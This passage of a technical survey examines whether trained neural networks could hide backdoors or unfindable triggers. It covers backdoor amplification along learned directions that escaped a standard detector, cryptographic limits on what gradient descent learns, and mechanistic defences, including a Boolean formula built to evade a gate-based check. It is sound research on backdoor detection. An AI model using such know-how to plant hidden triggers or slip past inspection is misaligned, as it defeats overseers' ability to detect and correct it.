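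Honest networks of this shape may nevertheless contain very close collisions if the two images can differ by more than one grey level per pixel. With differences of up to 255 levels, the formulas in Bogdanov and colleagues' 2025 paper suggest that the network places some pairs about 5 × 10⁻⁹ times as far apart as their distance as images would suggest. Efficient algorithms seem unable to find pairs with a ratio below about 2 × 10⁻³. Both figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

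### Collisions that owe nothing to learning

All of these collisions are fixed when the trainer draws A, before training starts, so neither the data nor the updates can affect which inputs collide in the first layer. Two networks with the same A would have the same colliding pairs even if one learned to recognise shoes and the other to read X-rays. The theorem therefore shows that training can leave hidden structure in place, but gives no reason to think gradient descent could create any.

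The structure is also quite different from a backdoor that switches on new behaviour, because no part of an honest network checks for z or responds to it. A collision only makes the network treat one input as it treats another, so it can only produce a response that the network already gives elsewhere. That could still do harm, for example if a dangerous item collided with a harmless one in a security system. However, adding z to an ordinary image changes each pixel by a single grey level, and a good network ought to treat the two images alike anyway. Bogdanov and colleagues had to scale z up to make the difference visible in their demonstration.

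Neither people nor the model itself can make use of an honest network's collisions. Having A among its weights does not give the model z, so to exploit a collision it would have to solve the same search problem as everyone else, and someone would then have to supply the right input. Ordinary data will practically never contain a colliding pair by chance.

Cryptographers normally see unfindable collisions as a good thing. Any function that compresses its input has collisions, and a hash function is secure if nobody can find them. Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) use the hardness of finding collisions to build a hash function that preserves distances, with no exceptions that an efficient adversary can find.

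It is still surprising that the hardness comes from multiplying by random real numbers. Most cryptography depends on exact arithmetic in carefully chosen structures, and small changes tend to destroy its security. Engineers multiply by random real numbers for reasons unrelated to secrecy, so the result is a counterexample to the idea that cryptographic hardness can get into a neural network only by design.

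### What survives when the first layer is trained

Most networks train their first layer, and even a tiny update changes which inputs collide. In the worked example, raising one weight by 0.001 moves one entry of Az by 0.001 for every sign vector z. That is about 17 times the permitted 6 × 10⁻⁵, so almost none of the ten billion solutions would remain solutions.

Other close collisions would take their place, because any layer that compresses this much must have them. Consider only the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs made of zeros and ones. If the absolute values of the weights in each row add up to about 800, as they do for random normal weights, each of the 50 features stays within a range of width 800. Divide each range into slightly fewer than 2²⁰ equal intervals. This gives fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of intervals, so two different inputs must share a combination, and all their features agree to within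 about 0.0008. This holds however the weights were chosen or trained.

The hardness is much less certain to survive training. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's proof works for several kinds of random matrix, including ones with uniformly distributed entries, but training produces correlated weights that follow no known distribution. Training may also make collisions easy to find. If a trained layer becomes almost insensitive to one of its inputs, anyone can produce a collision just by changing that input.

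Researchers can find collisions in conventional image networks. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes networks that ignore large changes to an image even when these change what it shows. In *Depth and Representation in Vision Models* (2022), gradient descent found inputs that gave nearly the same values as a given image in a layer of an untrained ResNet50, a common image network, even as the inputs moved further from that image. Tests on a later layer suggested that training does not remove this ambiguity. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) presents a method for finding images from quite different classes that a standard model classifies with the same high confidence.

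These networks do not meet the second condition, so their collisions can arise in later layers, which Theorem 7 does not cover. The collisions are also far looser than those counted above. Closer ones could remain hidden in the same networks, but nobody has shown that they are hard to find.

Language models have discrete, bounded inputs, as the third condition requires. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact collisions between prompts have probability zero in standard transformers, even after training. For any two different prompts, the weights that give both exactly the same final internal state form a set of zero volume, and gradient descent from random initial weights almost surely never lands in it. The researchers also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions. In Meta's open-weight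 Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two last-layer states was 0.62.

Neither result rules out near-collisions, and a sample of a few billion pairs would almost certainly miss any as rare as those in the worked example. The counting argument also applies here. The final state of Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, so if each number takes 16 bits, there are at most 2^65,536 possible states. The model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows roughly 2^68,000 different prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of them must end in exactly the same state once the computer rounds its results. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof does not cover rounding because it treats the values as exact real numbers. It is unknown how hard it would be to find two such prompts.

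Hardness can also depend on details that ordinary networks lack. In *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) studied the related problem of finding two sets of binary weights that give a single-layer network the same labels on fixed data. They found an overlap gap in the compressing case when the activation function switches rapidly between +1 and −1, which ordinary activation functions do not do. Even with this activation function, they had to add an error-correcting code to exclude pairs of nearly identical weights.

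### Usable directions that learning does create

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) argues instead from what networks learn. It claims that any network trained to distinguish two classes must represent the difference somehow, and that an attacker can use the corresponding direction in its internal activations to push an input from one class to the other. On this view, an attacker only has to identify a backdoor channel that training has already created.

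They tested the idea on two kinds of image classifier, ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, using everyday photographs and three sets of medical images. For each of 16 combinations of model and classes, they located a direction in the trained network, altered the weights of one layer to amplify it, and optimised a change to the input to exploit it. The altered networks misclassified between 85% and 100% of the changed images as intended, while the unaltered networks did so for between 0% and 96% of the same images, with a median of about 52%. For a Vision Transformer that sorts blood cells, altering the weights raised the rate from 0% to 89%.

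So the natural directions are often usable, but to widely varying degrees, and amplification usually accounts for much of the effect. The comparison may understate the effect in the unaltered networks, since the researchers optimised the images for the altered ones. In some cases, the alteration also reduced accuracy on ordinary images. One ResNet18 that classifies tissue samples fell from 93% to 84%.

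The directions themselves are easy to find, so they are not hidden. Eggen and colleagues found them with logistic regression, a basic statistical method, by comparing a network's activations on examples of the two classes. Anyone with the model and some suitable images could do the same. The collisions in a frozen random layer are hard to find, but they do not come from learning or have a real effect on behaviour, as these directions do.

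Eggen and colleagues conjecture that the attacker's amplification is undetectable. Neural Cleanse, a standard detection program, flagged none of the 16 altered networks, but that is only one program. An inspector can also estimate the amplified direction from the model and examine the weights along it, whereas the direction in Goldwasser and colleagues' sparse PCA construction is a random secret. Eggen and colleagues think the inspector still could not tell a planted amplification from a strong learned feature, but they cannot prove this without a known distribution for trained weights.

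Choudhary and colleagues have a proof for trained image classifiers, but to get it they changed what counts as a clean model. Their clean reference is the original network with Gaussian noise added to some of its weights. They justify this by showing that, under certain conditions, the noisy network gives the same labels as the original, so a fair detector should accept both. Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy weights no longer come from the distribution that training produces. This objection matters especially for networks without an attacker, because the noise hides the planted signal, and ordinary training does not add such noise to the finished weights.

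## The case that gradient descent cannot build cryptographic functions

The collisions in a frozen random layer exist before training starts, so gradient descent only has to preserve them. But it would have to build a signature check or a punctured function weight by weight, and a good deal of theory and experiment suggests that it can't. This evidence is about exact cryptographic functions, which may not be the only way for a network to end up with unfindable inputs or an unrecognisable mechanism.

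### Functions that no efficient method can learn

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, in *How to Construct Random Functions*, built pseudorandom functions from any one-way function. The definition implies that no efficient learner can learn such a function from examples. Suppose a learner studies some inputs and outputs, then predicts an output bit for a new input and is right with probability 1/2 + ε. If the function were truly random, the new output would be independent of the earlier ones, and the learner would be right exactly half the time. Checking the learner's prediction therefore distinguishes the pseudorandom function from a truly random one with advantage ε. By definition, this advantage must be negligible for every efficient learner.

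Gradient descent is an efficient learner when the network size and the number of steps are polynomial, so the argument applies to it for any architecture. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) credits Kearns and Valiant with establishing this cryptographic approach to learning. Their hardness results hold even when the learner may output any efficient predictor, including one of a different type from the target.

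Networks can compute cryptographic functions, but training on examples will not find the weights that do so. Assuming that certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, Qian constructs small networks with two hidden layers of ReLU units that no efficient algorithm can learn from random examples, even error-free ones. The number of examples needed to determine the key is only proportional to its length, but the obvious way to find the key is to try every possibility. For larger architectures, *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks* (2026) gives explicit transformer designs for three families of hash functions.

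In these results, the learner sees only inputs and outputs, not the weights. To produce an unrecognisable mechanism this way, training would have to find the function without leaving its key readable in the weights.

### Parities on 50 bits

Gradient descent also fails on some functions that other methods learn easily. The standard example is a parity, which depends only on whether a secret subset of the input bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. If v is a string of d bits that marks the subset, the parity is

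h(x) = (−1)^(v·x)

Each example gives one linear equation for v modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations. With 50 bits, 60 random examples determine the subset with probability above 99.9%.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how much the gradient depends on which parity is the target. Let p(x) be the network's output, and let the loss F be half the mean squared error. Then

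∇F(w) = E[p(x) ∇p(x)] − E[h(x) ∇p(x)]

The first term is the same for every target. The second measures how well the target correlates with the derivatives of the network's output. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and no function can correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions at once. More precisely, the squares of its correlations with all of them add up to at most its own mean square. Averaging over a set H of possible targets gives

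Var ≤ G(w)² / |H|

Here Var is the mean squared distance between the gradient for a random target and the average gradient over all targets. G(w)² bounds the mean squared length of ∇p(x). The inequality holds for every differentiable architecture.

There are 2⁵⁰ parities on 50 bits, so the choice of target typically changes the gradient by no more than 2⁻²⁵ of its scale G, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Rounding in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can cause a larger error than that, up to 6 × 10⁻⁸ of a number's size. Sampling adds far more noise, because a gradient averaged over B examples has a random error of roughly G/√B. Reducing that error to the size of the signal would take about 2⁵⁰ examples per step, as many as there are possible inputs. Gaussian elimination solves the same problem with 60 examples.

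The bound is an average over targets, so the gradient could be large if the weights were already biased toward the right subset, but earlier gradients would do almost nothing to push them that way. In the experiments of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units learned small parities but did not visibly improve on guessing at around d = 30.

### Statistical queries

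Learning theorists explain this failure with a restricted learner that never sees individual examples. It submits a query, a function φ(x, y) of an input and its label, and receives the average value of φ to within some tolerance τ. The gradient of a loss is an average of this kind, so gradient descent on the whole data distribution is one of these learners.

According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), one query with tolerance τ can test only about 1/τ² parities. At a tolerance of 0.001, that is about a million of the 10¹⁵ parities on 50 bits, so testing them all would take about a billion queries. A single labelled example gives an exact equation for the secret subset, but averaging over many examples mixes these equations together.

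*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) describes two weaknesses in the theory as an account of real training. The theory allows the errors in the answers to be as unhelpful as possible, but the noise in real training is not adversarial. It also proves only that every algorithm fails on some parity, which doesn't explain why networks struggle with a particular one, such as the parity of all the bits. Shoshani and Shamir prove that the number of steps needed to learn such a parity grows exponentially with its number of bits, at least for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, random normal starting weights and a little random noise added to each update. The constants are too loose for the theorem to cover 50 bits, where experiments already fail.

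*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) analyses ordinary stochastic gradient descent without the added noise. This method updates the weights after each example. The paper applies it to periodic functions that extend parities to continuous inputs. Two-layer networks cannot learn these functions in polynomially many steps, because the useful part of each gradient is so weak that the weights move almost as in a random walk.

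According to *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026), a randomly initialised transformer with long enough inputs almost surely has many input strings for which changing any one bit doesn't affect the output. The paper also proves that functions with no such strings, such as parity, are unlearnable when the input is long enough. A random function of n bits has on average one such string among its 2ⁿ inputs, so a pseudorandom function is very close to the functions proved unlearnable.

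### Exact circuits and branches that never fire

Parities are also rigid, meaning that an almost correct version does no better than guessing. A network that computes the parity of 24 of the 25 bits in the secret subset is right on exactly half of all inputs. Hash functions have a similar property, since changing a single input bit changes the output unpredictably. An almost correct signature check does not lower the loss, so training has no gradual slope to follow toward a correct one.

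A finished circuit might not last long either, because later updates keep changing the weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites Hahn and Rofin's result that the loss landscape around parity is very steep for transformers, so small changes in the weights can undo the solution. This part of the argument is weaker than the last, because a discrete calculation can survive small weight changes if each unit's input is well away from its threshold.

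A backdoor that activates only on rare inputs has a further problem, the lack of gradient already described for the signature check. The reason is easy to see in a network with one hidden layer. Unit j outputs ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), and the network multiplies this by an output weight uⱼ. By the chain rule, the gradient for wⱼ is the average over training examples of

(∂ℓ/∂N) · uⱼ · 1[wⱼ·x + bⱼ > 0] · x

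where ℓ is the loss on one example and N is the network's output. The factor 1[...] is 1 if the unit fires and 0 if it does not. If the unit fires on no training example, its gradient is exactly zero, and so is the gradient for uⱼ. Training data can then neither build the branch nor repair it.

If random data pass a check with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the expected number of passes in ten trillion random examples is about 3 × 10⁻²⁶. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the gradient offsets the decay. With a constant learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, 100,000 steps would reduce an idle branch's weights to about 5% of their original size.

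The argument assumes that the branch has its own weights. In most trained networks the same weights serve many purposes, so updates made for common inputs also change the network's behavior on inputs that never occur. Some activation functions never reach exactly zero gradient. A circuit could also form while ordinary examples still use it, then become inactive when later training changes the layers before it.

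### A starting point that can learn anything learnable

These limits on gradient descent do not hold for every choice of starting weights. As Abbe and Sandon (2020) note in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, a trainer who knows the target can set the weights to compute it before training begins. They also prove a result for a trainer who doesn't know the target. For any efficient learning algorithm, there is a polynomial-size network, with specially designed starting weights, that ordinary gradient descent trains to almost the same accuracy.

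The design makes the network work like a computer that uses its weights as memory. Each training example supplies data, and each update to the weights carries out the next part of an algorithm, which for parities can be Gaussian elimination. Training must use one example at a time, so that the details of each example reach the weights. If the trainer instead averages over all inputs and adds a tiny amount of noise, the network cannot learn parities in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, whatever its initial weights. Abbe and Sandon prove this for sufficiently large n, within generous limits on the learning rate and the size of the gradients.

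The universality result is good evidence that gradient descent is not inherently incapable of exact computation. But it is a poor model of ordinary training, which starts from random weights. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training from a random start fails on any target that random networks cannot predict at all. The universality result also does not show that gradient descent can learn pseudorandom functions, because there is no efficient learner for the network to emulate.

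### Sparse parities and visible intermediate steps

Training from a random start can work when the parity involves few bits. If a learner knows that the subset contains exactly 3 of the 50 bits, there are only 19,600 possibilities, and under the variance bound the target can change the gradient by at most about 0.7% of its scale. With 25 of the 50 bits, there are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ possibilities. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reviews earlier work in which standard networks learned parities of k bits out of n in about n^O(k) steps. The loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

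Paren's own experiments tested how long the input can be for networks to still learn parity when half of the input bits matter. Simple three-layer networks reliably learned parities on 16-bit inputs from 8,000 examples and on 22-bit inputs from 80,000. The 8,000 examples are about an eighth of the 65,536 possible 16-bit strings, so the networks did not need to see every input. Transformers learned parities on 20-bit inputs with 240,000 examples and 300,000 training steps. At 22 bits, they reached only 70% accuracy on new inputs with the same amount of data.

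Repeating examples helped the transformers. With 10,000 steps and new examples in every batch, they could not fit parities on 12 bits or more, but they learned parities on 16 bits when they saw the same 8,000 examples repeatedly. All these problems are small. A half-size parity on 50 bits has about 180 million times as many possible subsets as one on 22 bits.

Training can do much better if the data show the intermediate steps. The parity of 50 bits is hard to learn in one go, but a network can also compute it as a running total:

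s₁ = x₁, and sₜ = sₜ₋₁ ⊕ xₜ

where ⊕ is addition modulo 2. Each new value depends on only two bits. If the training data include every sₜ, the network has to learn one easy rule and apply it 49 times.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated the benefit of training on intermediate results with sets of k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down. The target was the parity of the slopes. They trained one network on only the parity for 20,000 steps, and another on both the parity and the individual slopes for 2,500 steps. The second network did better, and the gap grew rapidly with k until the first network made no progress.

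*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that polynomially many approximate gradients are not enough to train a transformer to compute parity without intermediate steps, but that training succeeds with those steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* derives a favourable learning guarantee for the parity of all the bits when the model writes out intermediate values, and a much worse one when it does not.

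An attacker could put the intermediate values of a secret circuit into the training data. Ordinary data may well contain worked examples of public algorithms, including ciphers, but there is no reason to expect them to show the steps of a calculation with a key that nobody has chosen. Public examples might teach a network the components of cryptographic functions, but they would not connect those components to a trigger.

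### Experiments on ciphers and random number generators

In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested several functions that take 100-bit inputs and have short definitions. They trained three language-model architectures, with between one and two billion parameters, from scratch on 200 labelled examples, half of them set aside for validation. They also trained a 75-million-parameter model on 100,000 examples of some tasks. For comparison, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking to propose up to five programs that might explain the 200 examples, and kept the one that did best on the validation half. The table gives accuracy on new inputs, where guessing scores 50%.

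| Function of 100 bits | Large networks, 200 examples | 75M network, 100,000 examples | Proposed programs, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 3 bits | 49.7–54.3% | not reported | 100% |
| Parity of 10 bits | 50.3–51.3% | 50.7% | 100% |
| Cellular-automaton parity | 49.4–50.2% | 50.4% | 100% |
| SHA-256 parity | 49.8–51.0% | not reported | 50.1% |

The parity tasks are hard for gradient training but not for every learning method, because a search over programs finds the rule from the same few examples. But neither method learned the parity based on SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. Two hundred examples is very little for training a large network from scratch, so the column for the 75M network is the better test of gradient descent. That network fitted all its training examples perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. It did learn the cellular-automaton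 task on 20-bit inputs, with 99.9% accuracy.

Networks do much better on random number generators that nobody designed for security. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on linear congruential generators, which produce each number from the last by the rule

xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m

The transformers predicted sequences with values of a and c that they had not seen in training, for a fixed modulus m as large as 2³². When the modulus was also new, they succeeded for moduli up to 2¹⁶. Training had therefore produced exact modular arithmetic, which contradicts the idea that gradient descent can only learn approximations.

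Tao and colleagues also identified the method a trained network used. For m = 2048, the network represented each number in binary. It copied the low digits from a number a power of two steps earlier in the sequence, since those digits repeat at that distance, and used them to compute the higher digits. This is evidence against an unrecognisable mechanism in one favourable case, since the researchers knew which rule had generated the data.

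A harder family of generators scrambles the hidden number before releasing part of it. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained models to predict these generators, using up to about 50 million parameters and 5 billion tokens of data. For moduli m up to 2²², the models were over 90% accurate after seeing about ½√m outputs, or roughly 1,000 at the largest modulus. From 2²⁰ upward, training stalled within the 75,000-step budget unless the data included easier examples with a smaller modulus.

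The models succeeded without being given the multiplier a, which published attacks on these generators assume is known. But the version that the numerical library NumPy uses by default has a 128-bit state, and predicting it would take about 2⁶³ outputs if the same scaling held.

The results on ciphers follow the same pattern. An affine cipher replaces each letter using the rule ax + b modulo the size of the alphabet, which leaves only 312 possible keys for English. In *Using Modular Arithmetic Optimized Neural Networks To Crack Affine Cryptographic Schemes Efficiently* (2025), a network with modular arithmetic and letter statistics built into its design recovered the key with over 96% accuracy from texts of 100 or 500 letters. Modern block ciphers scramble their input in many rounds. According to the survey *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026), networks can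 sometimes tell the output of a version with fewer rounds from random data, but this success does not extend to the full ciphers.

*Conformal Prediction for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) reports an apparent exception. Its network classified handwritten digits encrypted with AES, the most widely used modern cipher, with 36.88% accuracy, where guessing gives about 10%. But the images were all encrypted with the same key and the same initialisation vector, a value that is supposed to change with each encryption. Two images that start with identical data then have identical ciphertext at the start, and images of digits share large blank areas. The network could exploit this repetition without learning anything about AES. With a new key for each image, accuracy fell to 9.56%.

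### Recovering a key and ending up with one

Nearly all of these results show that training fails to match a function someone else picked, but a hidden mechanism would not have to match a function chosen in advance. An efficient program can draw a random key and write out a pseudorandom function that uses it, even though no efficient program can recover a key that someone else has drawn. The unlearnability theorems therefore don't rule out a training run that ends in some pseudorandom function whose key came from the initial weights or the order of the data.

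The gradient bounds leave the same gap. They limit how much the target influences the weights, but noise and whatever all the targets have in common still move the weights. The 75M network that fitted 100,000 examples of the ten-bit parity and then scored 50.7% on new inputs still computes some function on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. The score shows that this function is not the target, but it doesn't show whether an efficient algorithm could describe the function from the weights.

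But randomness alone doesn't make a pseudorandom function. The network also needs an exact circuit that uses the key, and to act as a backdoor, the circuit must stay inactive on ordinary inputs. Such a circuit is rigid and its dormant branches receive no gradient, so training is very unlikely to assemble one by accident, though nobody has proved that it can't. Both arguments are much weaker against a mechanism that is inexact but still hard to recognise.

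## The case that trained networks can be obfuscated without cryptography

Christiano and colleagues doubt that training would produce their obfuscated, punctured function, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense. ARC describes such a network as "punctured and obfuscated".

A network is punctured, in this loose sense, if it behaves as intended on nearly all inputs and differently on a few rare ones. It is obfuscated if studying its weights does not reveal which part of the computation causes the different behavior. Neither property requires a key or an exact circuit, so most of the reasons gradient descent cannot build cryptographic functions don't apply.

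ARC's main evidence is that people still cannot interpret most trained networks. That is only the weakest sense of "hidden", because the rare behaviour would also have to evade computer programs to escape detection. An efficient program that took a trained network and an input, and reliably flagged the input whenever the network handled it abnormally, would therefore seriously undermine the claim.

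Christiano and colleagues call this kind of detector a mechanistic defence if it examines how the model computes its answer. They prove that a very simple one works for decision trees. Thomas Read found an example where a similar idea fails for Boolean formulas.

### Leaf depth in decision trees

A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, branching left or right until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. Each check halves the set of inputs that remain on the path, so a leaf at depth d receives a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of all inputs.

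Suppose an attacker changes a tree f into f\*, and the two give different answers on the trigger x\*. The trigger reaches a leaf at depth d in f and one at depth d\* in f\*. Together, the two paths check at most d + d\* bits. Any other input with the same values for those bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. If they may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, then

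2^−(d + d\*) ≤ ε

When ε is tiny, at least one of the two leaves must be deep. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the trigger is a random input drawn after the attacker has fixed f. If f has s leaves, at most a fraction s · 2⁻ᴰ of inputs reach depth D or beyond, so the trigger probably reaches a shallow leaf in f and must therefore reach a deep one in f\*. To detect the trigger, the defender only has to run the tree once and check the depth of the leaf that the input reaches.

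For example, suppose the trees have 1,000 leaves each and disagree on at most 2⁻⁴⁰ of inputs, or about one in a trillion. The defender flags every input that reaches depth 20 or more. In an honest tree, a random input reaches that depth with probability at most 1000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The defender misses the trigger only if it reaches depth 19 or less in f\*, which requires depth 21 or more in f and so happens with probability at most 0.05%.

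Ordinary training involves no attacker and no randomly drawn trigger, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. The check would still be informative, because anyone who ran an input to a leaf at depth 40 could see that the tree treats it as a one-in-a-trillion case. They could also list all 1,000 leaves and write down an input that reaches each one. A tree of this size might contain strange answers that training left by accident, but they could be found and recognised. It would be harder to decide which of the rare cases are harmful.

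### A formula with no rare gate inputs

A Boolean formula combines input bits with AND and OR gates. In the natural counterpart of the depth check, the defender runs the formula on an input and looks at the pair of values entering each gate. The defender flags the input if any gate receives a pair that it would hardly ever receive on random inputs.

Read's formula defeats this check. Write xy for "x AND y" and x ∨ y for "x OR y". With four input bits, the original function and the altered one are

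f = x₄x₃

f\* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃

The only input on which f and f\* disagree is 1110, for which f gives 0 and f\* gives 1. The table shows how this input passes through the six gates of f\*.

| Gate | Values entering on 1110 | Output | Probability of that pair | Probability of the gate's rarest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = x₄x₂ | 0, 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| b = x₁ ∨ a | 1, 0 | 1 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
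| c = bx₂ | 1, 1 | 1 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| d = x₄x₃ | 0, 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| e = c ∨ d | 1, 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| f\* = ex₃ | 1, 1 | 1 | 5/16 | 3/16 |

On 1110, every gate receives a pair with a probability of at least 1/4. With four bits there is little to hide, since 1110 is one input in 16. But the same pattern extends to any length, adding three gates for each extra bit. With 50 bits the formula has 144 gates, and the trigger, 49 ones followed by a zero, is one input in about 10¹⁵. Every gate still receives every possible pair with probability at least 1/8.

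Multiplying out the brackets exposes the change:

((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃

= (x₁x₂ ∨ x₄x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃

= x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃

= x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃

The last step drops x₄x₂x₃ because it is 1 only when x₄x₃ is also 1. This leaves the original function plus one extra term. In the 50-bit version, that term is x₁x₂…x₄₉, which equals 1 with probability 2⁻⁴⁹, so the gate check would now flag the trigger immediately.

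In the nested version, each stage of the chain usually outputs 1 because the last bit is 1. On the trigger, the last bit is 0, and the stage outputs 1 because all the earlier bits are 1. The next gate receives the same value in both cases, so the trigger is hard to detect from that value alone. A slightly better detector could easily find the trigger in this particular formula by comparing values from different parts of it. With 50 bits, the second-last stage outputs 1 while x₅₀ is 0 on only 2⁻⁴⁹ of inputs, so that combination would stand out.

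Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence for formulas might begin by rewriting them, but it is hard to know how to rewrite them. Multiplying out 50 brackets with two terms each, (a₁ ∨ b₁)(a₂ ∨ b₂)…, gives 2⁵⁰ terms, and nobody has an efficient method for finding the simplest form of an arbitrary formula.

Read's example also avoids one of the main objections to hidden mechanisms in trained networks. Gradient descent can't build a separate branch that never activates on the training data, but in this example every gate is used on ordinary inputs, and the rare behaviour comes from how the gates combine. But Read designed the formula by hand, and training would be unlikely to arrive at 144 gates when a single AND gate gives the right answer on practically all the data.

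### The open question about shallow circuits

Efficient defence is possible for decision trees but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. In Question 7.1, Christiano and colleagues ask whether it is possible for a class in between, circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. When the depth is logarithmic, doubling the number of inputs adds only a fixed number of gates to that path. These circuits compute the same functions as polynomial-size formulas, so the question is also whether any efficient defence works for every such formula, however the attacker arranges it.

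One general defence is to train several new models on samples of the suspect model's ordinary behaviour, run them on the input in question, and flag that input if the suspect model's output differs from the majority output. The samples almost never include the trigger, so the new models learn the original function. Christiano and colleagues prove that this works for every class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn.

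Shallow circuits probably cannot be learned efficiently, because Kearns and Valiant showed that no efficient algorithm can learn them if it is hard to compute cube roots modulo the product of two large unknown primes. But a class can be easy to defend even if it cannot be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues give the contrived example of functions that look completely random except at one input, where the program openly stores a special answer. No efficient learner could predict such a function from examples, but a defender only has to check whether the input is the stored exception. Christiano and colleagues were still looking for a natural class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, and their candidate is shallow circuits.

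The answer matters for neural networks because a network with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can be converted into a shallow circuit. This holds however wide the network is, because adding up many numbers takes only logarithmic depth. A defence for all shallow circuits would therefore cover a single pass through such a network, at least for randomly chosen triggers, and would be strong evidence against informal obfuscation. It would not automatically cover a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning, which takes many passes. A proof that no defence exists would be less informative, because it might again depend on circuits that training never produces.

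### Small trained networks

How readable are networks that training does produce? ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and update a set of hidden values h by the rule

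h ← ReLU(Wh + ux)

where x is the next number and W and u contain weights. A final set of weights turns the last h into a score for each position.

ARC's demanding standard for understanding these networks requires an analyst to work out a network's accuracy from its weights, without generalising from test runs.

| Parameters | Length of list | Hidden values | Accuracy | ARC's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
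| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 4 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 16 | 95.3% | Partial |

For the smallest of the three networks, the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients are positive and depend on which of six regions the pair (x₀, x₁) falls in. In four regions the difference always has the right sign. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about one part in 2¹¹. This tilts the network's dividing line slightly away from x₀ = x₁, so the network gives wrong answers in the thin wedge between the two lines. The wedge contains a fraction 1/(2π · 2¹¹) of inputs, or about one in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

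Ordinary training left this network with wrong answers on a rare set of inputs, so it is punctured in a loose sense. It is not obfuscated, because ten weights are enough to locate the whole set.

Checking regions one by one quickly becomes impractical because their number can grow exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and estimated the network's accuracy about as efficiently as testing on random inputs would. For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for hidden values with a recognisable role. One is approximately the largest number up to the step before last, or zero if all of those numbers are negative. Others depend on the largest number when one recent number is left out, which helps find the second-largest number.

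This accounts for five of the 16 hidden values. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and ARC could not describe them similarly. ARC used the same idea to design a network by hand, with 22 hidden values and 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained network's hidden values to those in the hand-designed one. ARC has offered the 432-parameter network as a public challenge, and would consider it a major breakthrough if someone could estimate its accuracy from the weights as efficiently as random testing does.

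The 432-parameter network is surprisingly hard to analyse for its size, but it is no evidence for unfindable inputs. It is wrong on 4.7% of lists, so a random search finds a mistake after about 21 attempts. Informal obfuscation would need rare errors and an unreadable mechanism in the same network. The 10-parameter network has rare errors, but its mechanism is readable.

### Partial accounts of larger networks

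Researchers have explained parts of many larger networks, and some of their results show that knowing a network's task and training data isn't enough to identify its algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks to add numbers modulo a fixed value. Small changes to the training settings or initial weights led to qualitatively different algorithms, even with the same training data, and some networks learned several in parallel.

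A network may also never learn the function it was trained to compute, in which case failing to find that function in the weights doesn't show that it is hidden. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes an attempt to reverse-engineer a small transformer that the researcher Stephen Casper had published as a puzzle. The solvers worked out how the network labels its inputs, but not the rule Casper had used to label the training data. They argue that the network never learned that rule.

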